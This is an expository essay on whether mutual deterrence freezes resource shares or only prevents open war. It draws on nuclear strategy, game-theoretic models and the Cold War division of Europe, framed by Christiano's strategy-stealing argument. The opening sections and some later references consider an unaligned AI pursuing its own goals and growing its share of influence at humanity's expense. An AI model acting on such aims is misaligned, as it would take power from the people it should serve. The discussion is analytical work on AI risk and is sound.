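# Does mutual deterrence fix resource shares or only prevent open conflict?

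## Deterrence, resource shares and the strategy-stealing argument

Under mutual deterrence, two rivals each refrain from attacking because the other could still retaliate with unacceptable harm. The usual example is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to wreck the other and never went to war with each other. Much of the writing on deterrence is about how stable such a standoff is, which leaves open what happens to the division of the world's resources while it lasts. Each rival might keep the share it began with, or the shares might keep shifting through small seizures, threats, faster growth on one side and the taking of unowned resources.

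In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that if humans start with 99% of the world's resources and have the help of aligned AI, which pursues what its human principals want, they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. This strategy-stealing argument is weaker if unaligned AI, which pursues its own goals, can use the other 1% to destroy everyone else. Mutual deterrence seems to address that problem, but how fully depends on whether it protects resource shares or only prevents open conflict.

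### Deterrence and compellence

Most of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who published *Arms and Influence* in 1966. Biddle (2020) explains his terms for military readers in *Coercion Theory*. In coercion, one side threatens harm and leaves the other to choose how to respond. Deterrence is coercion that keeps an adversary from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is coercion that makes an adversary do something or stop something already under way. Brute force differs from both because the stronger party takes what it wants, whatever the other side decides.

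Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that deterring and compelling differ in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road can wait, and whoever comes along chooses whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop, so that only the other driver can prevent the crash. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, since without one the target can put off complying forever. It needs an amount, because "go back" doesn't specify how far. And the target has to believe that giving way once will not bring a second demand. Biddle cites political scientist Alexander Downes's review of five empirical studies, which put the success rate of compellence at only about 35%.

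So threats tend to favor whoever already holds the resources, which gives some initial support to the idea that mutual deterrence fixes resource shares.

A deterrent threat can be one of denial (the attack will fail) or punishment (the attack may succeed, but the harm to the attacker will outweigh the gain). Nuclear deterrence has relied heavily on punishment, which requires weapons that still work after the enemy has struck. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought his contemporaries had missed how demanding this requirement is. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) responded to a journalist's remark that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He argued that the bombers would almost certainly never take off. Even if each stood at its own base, in a shelter that could survive anything except being inside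 the bomb crater, he put its chance of surviving the attack aimed at it at around one in a million.

On this account, deterrence depends on the ability to strike second. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without too many accidents or false alarms, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past fighters and missiles, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An enemy can look for a weakness in any of the six.

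In *Mutual Deterrence*, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) defined an "assured-destruction capability" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He was confident that American forces had this capability. Those on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he estimated that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A first-strike capability, by contrast, is the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces in a single attack. When neither side has one, deterrence is mutual, and each side has reason to keep it that way. McNamara argued against a missile defense system in a draft memorandum to President Johnson, saying that the Soviet Union would have to respond with more offensive weapons, which would leave the damage from a Soviet attack about as great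 as before.

McNamara was describing how to deter a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies, and his definition does not cover who grows richer in the meantime.

### The strategy-stealing argument

Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. Suppose the humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each as effective at acquiring influence. There are then 100 equal competitors, and by symmetry each should expect to end with the same amount. The AI should therefore expect to end with 1% and the humans, taken together, with 99%, even if the AI is single-minded and capable.

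The division into 99 groups comes from a theorem by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's game, each player chooses an action, and the actions, together with some unknown fact about the world, determine each player's share of a prize. Shares are never negative and always add up to one. The game is symmetric, meaning that if players swap places and take their actions with them, their shares swap too and nothing else changes. Players belong to coalitions, and each coalition has a policy, which is a possibly random rule for choosing its members' actions.

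Under the theorem, if a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1, then given everyone else's policies it has a policy that yields at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. Setting k = 100 gives the 99% in Christiano's example. To prove the theorem, Taylor splits the majority into k − 1 teams, each the size of the minority, and has each team draw its actions independently from the minority's policy. Every team is then in the same position as the minority and expects the same share. Since the minority is one of at least k equal teams, it can expect no more than 1/k of the prize.

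Taylor also proved that in some games a majority can get far more than its proportional share. If the prize goes only to players who pick the most popular of a thousand actions, a majority that secretly agrees on a random choice takes nearly everything, since outsiders have one chance in a thousand of guessing it. Small coalitions therefore have no general guarantee at all.

A majority does not always get a share proportional to its size. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, which the smaller group splits. Two allies who pick different colors will always beat the other three, because one ally is bound to be in the smaller group and collects more than the other pays. If the payoffs are rescaled to add up to one, the other three get at most half, despite being 60% of the players. This happens because three players cannot divide evenly into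 teams of two to copy the allies' strategy. A 99-to-1 split avoids this problem because 99 players divide evenly into groups of one, which is partly why it makes a clean example.

The doubtful step is applying the result from the game to the world. This step relies on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has one that gains about as much flexible influence. The name comes from proofs in game theory that a second player cannot have a guaranteed win in certain games, since the first player could have used the same strategy. The humans don't have to copy the AI's strategy, as long as an equally good one is available to them and they find it.

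"Flexible" influence means resources or power that the holder can later use for whatever purpose they choose. An unaligned AI may have a definite goal from the beginning, whereas people are still working out what they want, so it makes sense for them to gather what would be useful for almost any end. Some of the AI's strategies would not help people do this, but those strategies are also harmless. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an AI that receives 10% of all power and uses it to make paperclips. Humanity loses 10% of the future but no more, because paperclips do not bring in more power. The worrying strategies are those that increase the AI's share, and people would have reason to copy them.

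Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, but he regards it as a good default until someone identifies a specific way it fails. He discusses several possible failures himself, including a minority that threatens destruction the majority cannot threaten in return. Taylor's doubts were more technical. The majority must know something about the minority's policy to copy it. The best way to gather resources also depends on local facts such as location, so a group would have to copy a general method for turning its own circumstances into a plan, and Taylor saw no obvious way to define such a method.

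In the theorem, the prize always adds up to one. No player can destroy part of it, so the model cannot represent a war that ruins both sides. If mutual deterrence prevents such wars, it brings the world closer to Taylor's game in that respect. But it doesn't make the players equally good at gathering resources, and the proof depends on that symmetry.

### Survival, holdings and shares

Deterrence might protect an actor's survival, its holdings (the territory, factories, computing power and other resources it owns or controls), or its share of everyone's total holdings. A country can survive while losing provinces, and its share can shrink even if it keeps every province, because other countries' holdings may grow faster.

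Resource shares can shift even if two sides never fight and neither takes anything from the other. Suppose a large side starts with 99 units and grows at 5% a year, while a small side starts with 1 unit and grows at 15%, both continuously compounded. After t years, the large side has 99e^(0.05t) units and the small side has e^(0.15t). Their holdings are equal when e^(0.10t) = 99, so t = ln(99)/0.10, or about 46 years.

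| Years | Large side's holdings | Small side's holdings | Large side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 269 | 20 | 93% |
| 40 | 732 | 403 | 64% |
| 46 | about 990 | about 990 | 50% |
| 60 | 1,988 | 8,103 | 20% |
| 92 | about 9,850 | about 985,000 | 1% |

After 92 years, the side that began with 99% of resources has 1%, although it is about a hundred times richer than it was. It never suffered a loss that it could have threatened to avenge. The reversal is also hard to see early on, because after two decades of the small side growing three times as fast, the large side's share has fallen by only six percentage points.

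The speed of the shift depends on the gap between the growth rates, not on how high they are. With a gap of one percentage point, the same crossing would take about 460 years. With a wider gap, it happens very quickly. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an investor with $100 who loses half of it to a rival firm. The investor's money then doubles every year, while the rival's triples. After ten years, the investor has about $51,000 but less than 2% of the combined wealth.

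Whether a shrinking share counts as a defeat depends on what the resources are for. A population that cares only about its own comfort might be content with 1% of a vastly larger economy. But Christiano's argument concerns influence over the long-run future, which depends on relative share. A shrinking share can also threaten survival, because a rival with a hundred times the resources may be able to carry out the first strike Wohlstetter feared, one that leaves its victim nothing to retaliate with.

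If the strategy-stealing assumption held, the shares would stay as they are in the table's first row, because the large side could use whatever lets the small side grow at 15% and would grow at 15% too. So in this example deterrence prevents destruction, but keeping the shares fixed also requires something that equalizes growth rates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, treats failures of the assumption as a deeper threat than destructive conflict. He worries that value systems devoted to growth and power for their own sake could outcompete ones that include concern for things like beauty or the prevention of suffering, even among parties that have solved the technical problem of alignment.

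### How a share can change without open war

Unequal growth is one of four routes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how the country that leads in AI might gain a decisive advantage this way, without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. It sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop that country.

Another route is the small seizure or the proxy war, in which rivals back opposing local forces instead of fighting each other directly. As Schelling observed, no country is likely to go to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so every commitment has some threshold below which it does not operate. A rival can exploit this with salami tactics, a series of gains each too small to be worth a war. In the example above, taking one unit from the large side would reduce its holdings by about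 1% and double those of the small side.

A side may also hand something over because of a threat. This is called compellence, and if it works, holdings change hands without any fighting.

The remaining route is to take unowned resources, such as open seabed or resources in space. Suppose the example also includes 98 unclaimed units and the small side claims them all first, so that each side has 99. The large side's share has fallen from 99% to 50% although its own holdings are untouched, and it is hard to identify an act that its deterrent threat would have covered.

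People who accept that mutual deterrence can prevent all-out war still disagree about how far resource shares can change under it. One view is that deterrence freezes the existing division, because any attempt to change it significantly risks a war whose damage would outweigh the gain. Another is that deterrence prevents only open war, and rivalry continues through actions that fall below the threshold for retaliation or outside its reach. A third is that shares follow the power to threaten, so the side that can do more harm, or better bear it, extracts concessions until the division matches that power.

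## The view that mutual deterrence freezes the existing division

The main case for this view is the theory of the nuclear revolution, which the political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz did much to develop. It starts from the claim that neither side can win an all-out war under mutual deterrence. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis argued that the political consequences would be peace between the superpowers, few crises, and a status quo that would be "relatively easy to maintain." Two of the later essays on the book that Gavin introduces in *Book Review Roundtable* quote this central prediction. Green's *The Revolution that Failed*, a critical history of the theory, puts the prediction more strongly, saying that the status quo "should be entrenched."

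### Why conquest stops paying

An attacker normally gains more the further it advances. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that nuclear weapons reverse this, because the victim becomes more likely to retaliate and destroy the attacker as the stakes rise and the attacker gets closer to winning. He concluded that only small gains are safe, and that these are seldom worth a war.

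Waltz also thought leaders are more careful when a war could do them more harm. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia and blundered into the Crimean War with vague plans and little information. Waltz contrasted this with the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis.

Mutual deterrence also removes some of the military value of territory. A country that relies on conventional defense may seize a neighbor's land to give its armies room to fall back. If it can rely on retaliation instead, it doesn't need that room and has one less reason to expand.

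"Winning" a war here means ending up better off than if one had conceded, even if worse off than before the war. Jervis pointed out in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but better off than if they had let the Nazis succeed. Neither side could win an all-out nuclear war in this sense, because both would have done better to make whatever concessions would have avoided it.

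Waltz held that a modest arsenal can create this situation. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, which criticizes him, quotes his claim that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one." One reason is that missiles do not have to fight other missiles. The guns of the British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but a better missile on one side leaves the other side's missiles as destructive as before.

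In Gavin's roundtable, the political scientist Charles Glaser writes that a retaliating state has to destroy between tens and a few hundred targets to bring down its adversary's society. He puts each superpower's Cold War deployment at roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. If 200 warheads were enough, and all of them reached their targets, an attacker would have to eliminate more than 98% of a force that size to escape ruin, compared with more than 80% of a force of 1,000. Both are hard, but the second is much easier, so a "modest" force cannot be very small.

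*Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books by the theory's critics, also sets out the theory's implications for economic rivalry. If extra arms and allies cannot bring victory, a state can accept a deal that benefits it even when its rival benefits more. Nor does it need to attack a fast-growing rival before the rival turns its wealth into military superiority. These are reasons for a state not to fear a falling share of resources, but its share can still fall.

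### The defender's advantage in resolve

If any concession is better than nuclear war, the defender has as much reason to concede as the challenger has to hold back. To explain why the status quo should survive, the theory also needs a claim about resolve, the willingness to run risks and bear harm to get one's way. When neither side can win by force, the side with more resolve should prevail. Waltz presumed that people defending their own territory usually have more resolve than people trying to annex someone else's. Would-be attackers know this, which deters them further.

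Jervis supported the same conclusion with prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice in which losses usually hurt more than equal gains please (d'Ambruoso 2021, *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*). If a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, a state that stands to lose a province will accept about twice the risk of disaster that its rival will accept to gain it, even if the province is worth the same to both.

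Defenders had this advantage before 1945, but a challenger with a stronger army could overcome it. Jervis thought mutual vulnerability magnified the advantage by removing that option. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann also found, in a large study of nuclear coercion, that nuclear weapons help states deter but not compel.

However, the argument assumes that both sides agree on who is defending. *Just Like Yesterday?* quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who observed that what one side considers "an innocent deterrent" may look to the other like a threat meant to extract something. A state may start a crisis because it thinks its existing position is in danger, and a single crisis can involve several issues, with each side defending its position on some of them. If both see themselves as the defender, each will expect the other to back down, so the defender's advantage, which should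 have kept the peace, makes both more willing to take risks.

### Powell's model of guns and butter

In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) models mathematically how two armed states can remain at peace. In each of infinitely many periods, a state divides its limited resources between what it values for its own sake ("butter") and military power ("guns"), and decides whether to attack. According to Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, Powell's arms do not accumulate from one period to the next. So the choice is more like deciding how many soldiers to employ each year than building up a stockpile.

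Powell established conditions under which the game has a peaceful equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither state attacks and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. One pair of peaceful payoffs is better for both states than any other, and Powell showed that it is produced by exactly one equilibrium in which the states' choices depend only on their current situation. The economists Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite the model for the idea that nations arm to deter attack and thereby preserve the status quo.

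A simplified example with invented numbers shows why neither side attacks. Two states, A and B, each receive 100 units a year, spend 20 on arms and consume the other 80. If they fight, each side's chance of winning equals its share of all arms. The war permanently destroys a quarter of their combined income, and the winner takes the rest and no longer needs an army. An attacker would have a 50% chance of getting 150 units a year, an average of 75. Each state gets 80 in peace, so neither attacks. But if B cuts its arms spending to 10, A's chance of winning rises to two-thirds and its average from attacking rises to 100. Peace therefore depends on both sides continuing to spend on arms.

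Now suppose B's income has doubled to 200 and it spends 40 on arms. A's chance of winning is one-third and the prize is 225 units, so war is still worth 75 to A and peace 80. For B, war is worth 150 and peace 160. Neither attacks, although B's share of total income has risen from one-half to two-thirds.

The reasoning that keeps the peace in this example works equally well for both divisions of income, so it cannot explain why a particular division would last. In models of this kind, the modeler assumes constant shares. In Powell's model, states can spend on arms or consumption but not on investment, so they cannot consume less now in order to grow. In Fearon's own model, each state receives the same amount of resources at the start of every period, which rules out growth.

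The models are more informative about how many arms peace requires. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, arms do accumulate, and an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many as the defender. Two equal states that find peace worth the cost of arming build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(*m* − 1). Each therefore builds one unit if an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, three if it needs 1.5 times as many, and eleven if it needs 1.1 times as many. As *m* approaches 1, the number each must build grows without limit.

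Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, similarly finds that as attacking becomes easier, states at peace have to spend more on arms and are worse off, until war is the only equilibrium. Waltz's confidence in small arsenals amounts to a belief that nuclear weapons put the superpowers at the safe end of this range, where an attacker would need an enormous advantage.

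### The division of Europe

In Europe, the two sides did come to share an idea of where the line was, and they began bargaining over it before anyone had nuclear weapons. On October 9, 1944, Winston Churchill met Joseph Stalin in the Kremlin and wrote out how much influence each side should have in five countries. The International Churchill Society's *80th Anniversary of Churchill, Stalin, and the "Naughty Document"* (2024) reprints the list from Churchill's memoirs.

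| Country | Soviet Union | Britain and others |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | 90% | 10% |
| Bulgaria | 75% | 25% |
| Hungary | 50% | 50% |
| Yugoslavia | 50% | 50% |
| Greece | 10% | 90% |

According to Churchill, Stalin ticked the paper with a blue pencil and handed it back. The British minutes, in the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow, 9 October 1944* (1944), contain no percentages, but they record Churchill asking for "the first say" in Greece, as Stalin would have in Romania, and advising against the phrase "dividing into spheres" because it might shock the Americans. He was describing spheres of influence, regions in which rivals tacitly or openly accept one power's predominance. Etzioni (2015) adds in *Spheres of Influence* that this predominance falls short of the control of an occupier or colonizer.

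The foreign ministers haggled over the figures the next day, as the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow on 10 October 1944* (1944) shows. Vyacheslav Molotov wanted 75% of Hungary for the Soviet Union because the two countries shared a border and the Red Army was suffering losses in Hungary. He also wanted 90% of Bulgaria. His British counterpart, Anthony Eden, wanted more in Bulgaria than Britain's 10% in Romania, which he called "almost nothing." Molotov offered to accept 75% in Bulgaria if he could have 60% in Yugoslavia.

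Eden suggested that a permanent Soviet chairman could lead the commission supervising Bulgaria, with British and American members. Molotov calculated that this would give Moscow 34% instead of 90%. Eden eventually said he did not care so much about the figures.

This was a literal attempt to fix shares, but most of them did not last. According to *Churchill returns to Moscow*, the British were not eager to define what the percentages meant. Churchill later described them as "immediate wartime arrangements." Within five years, communist governments loyal to Moscow ruled Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and Yugoslavia, also communist, had broken with Stalin.

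Greece stayed with the West. The International Churchill Society credits Stalin with honoring the agreement there even when civil war broke out in December 1944, but *Churchill returns to Moscow* mentions evidence that Stalin had already decided not to intervene.

A percentage of influence inside a country is very hard to protect with a threat, because a rival can go from 75% to 80% by replacing a police chief, without anyone being able to say exactly when it happened. An army crossing a border is much easier to see. The division that lasted in Europe was the line between the armies, which ran through Germany. By 1949 there were two German states, and by 1955 they belonged to opposing alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

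Western governments respected this line even when they deplored what happened behind it. In November 1956, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, whose government had just announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. President Eisenhower's administration had come to office talking of liberating Eastern Europe, but it sent no forces. When Soviet-led armies invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 to end its liberal reforms, NATO again stayed out. The United States postponed arms control talks, which began the following year.

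Berlin was the exception to the tidy division. West Berlin was an enclave a hundred miles inside East Germany, surrounded by far larger Warsaw Pact forces. Khrushchev began threatening its status in late 1958. Gavin doubts that the United States would ever have guaranteed West Berlin without nuclear weapons, since it could not defend the city with conventional forces.

A threat to start a world war to defend half of Berlin was also hard to believe. In a 1961 paper for President Kennedy, Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the risk of general war for both sides, rather than to win a local battle. Kennedy never had to follow this advice. In August 1961, East Germany closed the border and began building a wall around West Berlin, which stopped East Germans from leaving but took no territory from the West.

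In August 1975, 35 states, including both superpowers, signed the Helsinki Final Act, which declared their frontiers inviolable. Soviet leaders had wanted this for years. But the signatories also agreed that frontiers could change by peaceful means and by agreement, so even the document that came closest to making the division of Europe official ruled out only changes by force.

For most of this period, the superpowers followed rules that neither had formally agreed to. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the result the "long peace." In a 1986 article that International Policy Digest quotes, he described it as the century's longest period of stability among the great powers. His list of the rules included respecting each other's spheres of influence, avoiding direct military confrontation, and tolerating odd but predictable arrangements, of which West Berlin is an example.

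According to an essay in E-International Relations, Gaddis emphasized another tacit understanding, that each side would let the other's reconnaissance satellites watch it, which made surprises less likely. Gaddis did not think that anyone had designed this system or that it was fair. In a passage quoted in Foreign Affairs, he wrote that the nations of the postwar era had "lucked into" it. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann was less satisfied with the rules of the superpower game, which he judged ethically flawed and ultimately unstable.

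### Nuclear weapons, armies and borders

The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were "essentially irrelevant" to this stability, because another conventional world war was terrible enough to deter everyone. In his analogy, a jump from the fiftieth floor may be more frightening to think about than a jump from the fifth, but anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will avoid both.

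Jervis replied that the Second World War had destroyed the regimes that started it but not the Allies, so a country considering a conventional war can still hope to be on the winning side. It can also hope to win quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967. For many years, most American officials believed that the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe without heavy losses. If nuclear weapons had not existed, Soviet leaders might have come to believe it too.

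Jervis's reply is persuasive about the risk of a major war, but it does not show that nuclear weapons explain the whole European settlement. He agreed with Mueller that the United States was deterred from liberating Eastern Europe even when it was the only nuclear power. Mutual nuclear deterrence did not yet exist, but the presence of the Red Army can explain American restraint in those years.

Hungary is a doubtful case for a similar reason. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whose book is covered in *Just Like Yesterday?*, describe the Soviet deterrent of the 1950s as minimal. They argue that it made an American attack less likely in peacetime but would have been a tempting target once war began. By 1968 both superpowers had large retaliatory forces, so Western restraint over Czechoslovakia fits either explanation.

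Berlin is better evidence for the nuclear explanation. If local armies had decided who held the city, the Warsaw Pact could have taken the western half whenever it chose. But the amount of deterrence needed to protect it depended on how badly Moscow wanted to change the map, and Jervis shared Mueller's view that the Soviet Union was "basically a satisfied power." Waltz attributed the long peace partly to bipolarity, the concentration of power in two states that could each see clearly where the danger lay. Green adds economic interdependence to the possible causes and concludes that the long peace is hard to use as a test of the theory.

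Green mainly objects that the superpowers did not behave as if the status quo were secure. In the 1970s, the United States built weapons for destroying Soviet missiles in their silos and drew up plans for a prolonged nuclear war. If neither side could gain an advantage, this was a waste of money. The theory's supporters blamed military organizations and hawkish politicians for the spending. Green thinks there were also strategic reasons, because the nuclear balance was more delicate than the theory implies.

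Glaser defends much of the theory, but he expects mutual vulnerability to last on the condition that the superpowers are economically and technically capable and respond to each other's improvements. This condition matters because the theory tells states not to worry about relative gains, yet a state that falls far enough behind may no longer be able to afford the response.

Deterrence and the armies in place did keep borders and alignments fixed. Between 1955 and 1989, neither alliance took territory from the other in Europe, and no country switched sides. Albania left the Warsaw Pact in 1968 but did not join NATO.

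Waltz and Jervis never claimed that economic shares would also stay fixed. Waltz counted "the rapid economic growth of some states" among the upheavals that the postwar peace had survived, along with decolonization and new technology. In 1981 he put American output at about a quarter of the world's and Soviet output at about half the American level, and noted that Japan was fast catching up with the Soviet Union. This did not worry him, because Japan could not compete with the superpowers militarily.

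Waltz asked whether nuclear states would be safe, which hardly depends on whether one grows faster than another. Differences in growth matter a great deal to Christiano's argument, which requires resource shares to stay the same. Even alignments were less firmly fixed than borders, since the Soviet sphere broke up in 1989–91 while both superpowers still had their arsenals.

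## The view that mutual deterrence prevents only open war

Many strategists agree that mutual deterrence prevents all-out war but expect rivals to keep competing by every means short of it, because threats of mutual ruin do not deter economic growth or small uses of force.

### The stability–instability paradox

The argument about small uses of force is nearly as old as the hydrogen bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010) quotes the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who surmised in 1954 that the new weapon would make full-scale war less likely and "widespread local aggression" more likely. At a National Security Council meeting in May 1958, Eisenhower skeptically repeated someone's remark that mutual deterrence was an umbrella under which countries could fight small wars. In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote what became the standard statement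 of the argument. Jervis summarized it in 1984, writing that the more secure the two sides are against all-out nuclear war, the less stable their relations become "at lower levels of violence."

In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a policy of massive retaliation, under which the United States might answer even a conventional invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. As Soviet nuclear forces grew, this threat became hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. As Kurita explains in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, each side's nuclear weapons still deter a nuclear attack, but neither side can rationally use them in response to anything much smaller. Conflict below the nuclear level then becomes much like conflict in a world without nuclear weapons, and the side with stronger conventional forces is free to use them. In Cold War Europe, the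 Warsaw Pact had the stronger conventional forces.

Suppose a state considers its own ruin a thousand times worse than losing a province. It would be irrational to accept certain ruin to keep the province, and a rival who knows this can take it. A threat of mutual ruin is believable only when the loss would be comparable to ruin, so many losses are too small for it to deter. Snyder thought that if both sides knew neither could disarm the other, they would be less inhibited about starting a conventional war, and even about using a few nuclear weapons.

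### Kroenig and Trager's model

*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager 2015) models this argument as a game. Two states divide something of size 1, and State 1 begins with a share *q*. Chance determines how much a conventional war would harm each state, and both states learn these amounts. State 1 then decides whether to start a conventional war. If it does not, State 2 decides whether to start one. If either does, both simultaneously choose whether to launch a nuclear first strike. The winner of a war gets everything.

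"Nuclear stability" in this model means that neither state has much to gain from striking first. Each state has a probability, *b*, of winning a nuclear war if it alone strikes first, and *b* is lower when more of the other side's weapons would survive the strike. A higher *b* also means less retaliation. If *N* is the harm from full retaliation, a first strike is worth *b* − *N*(1 − *b*) to the state that launches it.

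The game has two equilibria that matter. In one, neither state challenges the status quo, because each expects the other to launch a nuclear attack if either does. In the other, a conventional war breaks out if at least one state prefers it to the status quo and both prefer it to launching a first strike.

Suppose, for example, that each state has half of the prize, State 1 would win a conventional war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 0.05 by fighting. A conventional war is then worth 0.55 to State 1, which is more than the 0.50 it already has. Suppose also that *N* is 10 and that a first strike by either side would succeed 60% of the time. A first strike is then worth 0.6 − (0.4 × 10), or −3.4, so neither state would launch one and State 1 can safely start a conventional war.

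Now suppose State 1's first strike would succeed 97% of the time. The strike would be worth 0.97 − 0.3, or 0.67, so State 1 would launch it as soon as a conventional war began. State 2 knows this and would rather launch its own weapons than wait to lose them. Any war would therefore lead both sides to launch, so State 1 can no longer have the conventional war it wanted. A war in which both sides launch is worse than the status quo, so State 1 keeps its half.

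Kroenig and Trager proved that in this equilibrium, making first strikes less attractive never reduces the probability of conventional war and over some range increases it. The increase occurs only if at least one state is dissatisfied enough to fight, and it stops once a first strike is worth less to that state than the status quo. Beyond that point, the state would keep conventional any war it chose to start, so making a first strike even less attractive changes nothing. In the example, State 1 reaches this point when its chance of a successful first strike falls to about 95%.

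A state that is strong in nuclear weapons but weak in conventional ones has more reason to turn a conventional war into a nuclear one, which makes both sides more reluctant to start a war. Kroenig and Trager also describe a variant in which the satisfied state can give its rival part of the prize to avoid war. It might refuse if the alternative were a conventional war but agree if the alternative were a nuclear war it would lose. Instability then prevents the war but still changes how the prize is divided.

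The model does not refute the view that deterrence freezes the status quo. That view is close to the equilibrium in which no state dares to challenge anything, which Kroenig and Trager set aside because nuclear powers have often had low-level conflicts. In the model, states can also choose to use nuclear weapons only at the start of the war, so a state on the verge of losing everything cannot reconsider, although Waltz thought retaliation was most likely at that point.

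### Why the superpowers kept racing

Two books from 2020 argue that rivalry continued partly because the nuclear balance was not stable, as the paradox assumes it is. According to E-International Relations' summary of *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Lieber and Press (2020) argue that states with nuclear weapons still build arms, seek allies and compete for strategic territory because nuclear stalemate is hard to create, can be reversed, and does not deter everything.

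Lieber and Press date the start of mutual assured destruction to 1965, about 15 years after the American nuclear monopoly ended. Until a state can be sure of retaliating, it has reason to build up its forces, and its rival has reason to stop it from gaining that ability. Even afterward, each side may look for ways to limit the damage it would suffer in a war. Lieber and Press think that more accurate weapons and better sensors are now making arsenals easier to find and destroy.

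Green makes a similar case about the 1970s. Submarines were supposed to be the safest place for nuclear missiles, but a former senior American intelligence official told Green and a co-author that the United States could have destroyed every Soviet submarine then deployed "on a signal." The historian Marc Trachtenberg highlights this testimony in his contribution to Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021).

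Green also thinks that states can benefit from racing even if they never escape the stalemate. He argues that partial success helps both attackers and defenders, whereas Wohlstetter had said that a retaliatory force gets no prize for clearing only some of its six hurdles. If one side gets better at tracking submarines, the other has to worry whether it will still be able to retaliate in ten years. It may spend more on protecting its forces, start fewer crises or make political concessions. Henry Kissinger, for example, believed that American weapons aimed at Soviet nuclear forces would divert Soviet defense spending. The United States also used arms control to limit the number of weapons, where the Soviet Union was strong, while leaving room to compete on quality, where the Americans had the advantage.

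Craig and Amadae (2021), in a review that shares the title of Lieber and Press's book, doubt that a policy's persistence proves it rational. They point out that the United States refused to recognize communist China for thirty years, defended this on strategic grounds, and then dropped the policy. They also distinguish military planners, who prepared to win a nuclear war, from political leaders, who made major concessions over Berlin and Cuba to avoid one. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, thinks Green attacks a straw-man version of the theory.

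In the roundtable, Fiona Cunningham objects that a larger arsenal can bring peacetime benefits only if it affects what an adversary would do in a crisis, and that there is little evidence it does. Green answers that it is enough for the adversary to respond to uncertainty about its future ability to retaliate. He accepts that the stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War.

These objections mainly concern whether the arms race made sense. The superpowers did race, which is enough to show that mutual deterrence did not end their competition for military advantage. But Green's argument is hard to combine with the strong version of the paradox. Kroenig and Trager's model implies that if arsenals were precarious, both sides should have been more cautious about conventional war. Green acknowledges in the roundtable that his book leaves the paradox out.

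Trachtenberg infers that if effort can change the nuclear balance in ways that matter politically, the side that can afford more effort has an advantage. This matters for the division of resources because relative economic strength can then help decide how the political contest ends.

### Growth gives no occasion to retaliate

*Credible Commitments* compares a deterrent threat to a tripwire. Such a threat works against an invasion because an army sets it off by crossing a border on a particular day. A rival's faster growth involves no single act, so there is no clear moment to carry out the threat.

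In the earlier example, one side starts with 99% of resources and grows at 5% a year while its rival grows at 15%. Its share falls by about a tenth of a percentage point in the first year. Even when the share is falling fastest, around year 46, it loses only about 2.5 points a year. If this side would risk ruin only to save half of the world's resources, no year's loss is more than about a twentieth of what would justify a war, but the losses total 98 points after 92 years.

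Salami tactics also stay below a threshold, but each slice is an act by one side against the other. The victim can identify what it lost and when, and perhaps take it back. Growth comes from many decisions about investment, research and work, most of them made inside the rival's own borders. If the slower-growing side demands that its rival stop growing, it is trying to compel the rival rather than deter it, and it has to specify how much growth is too much and by when it must end.

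A state that feared a rising rival could once consider attacking before the rival grew too strong. Under mutual deterrence, such an attack would be as suicidal as any other. Deterrence therefore protects the faster-growing side while it grows, and may allow resource shares to shift more than they otherwise would.

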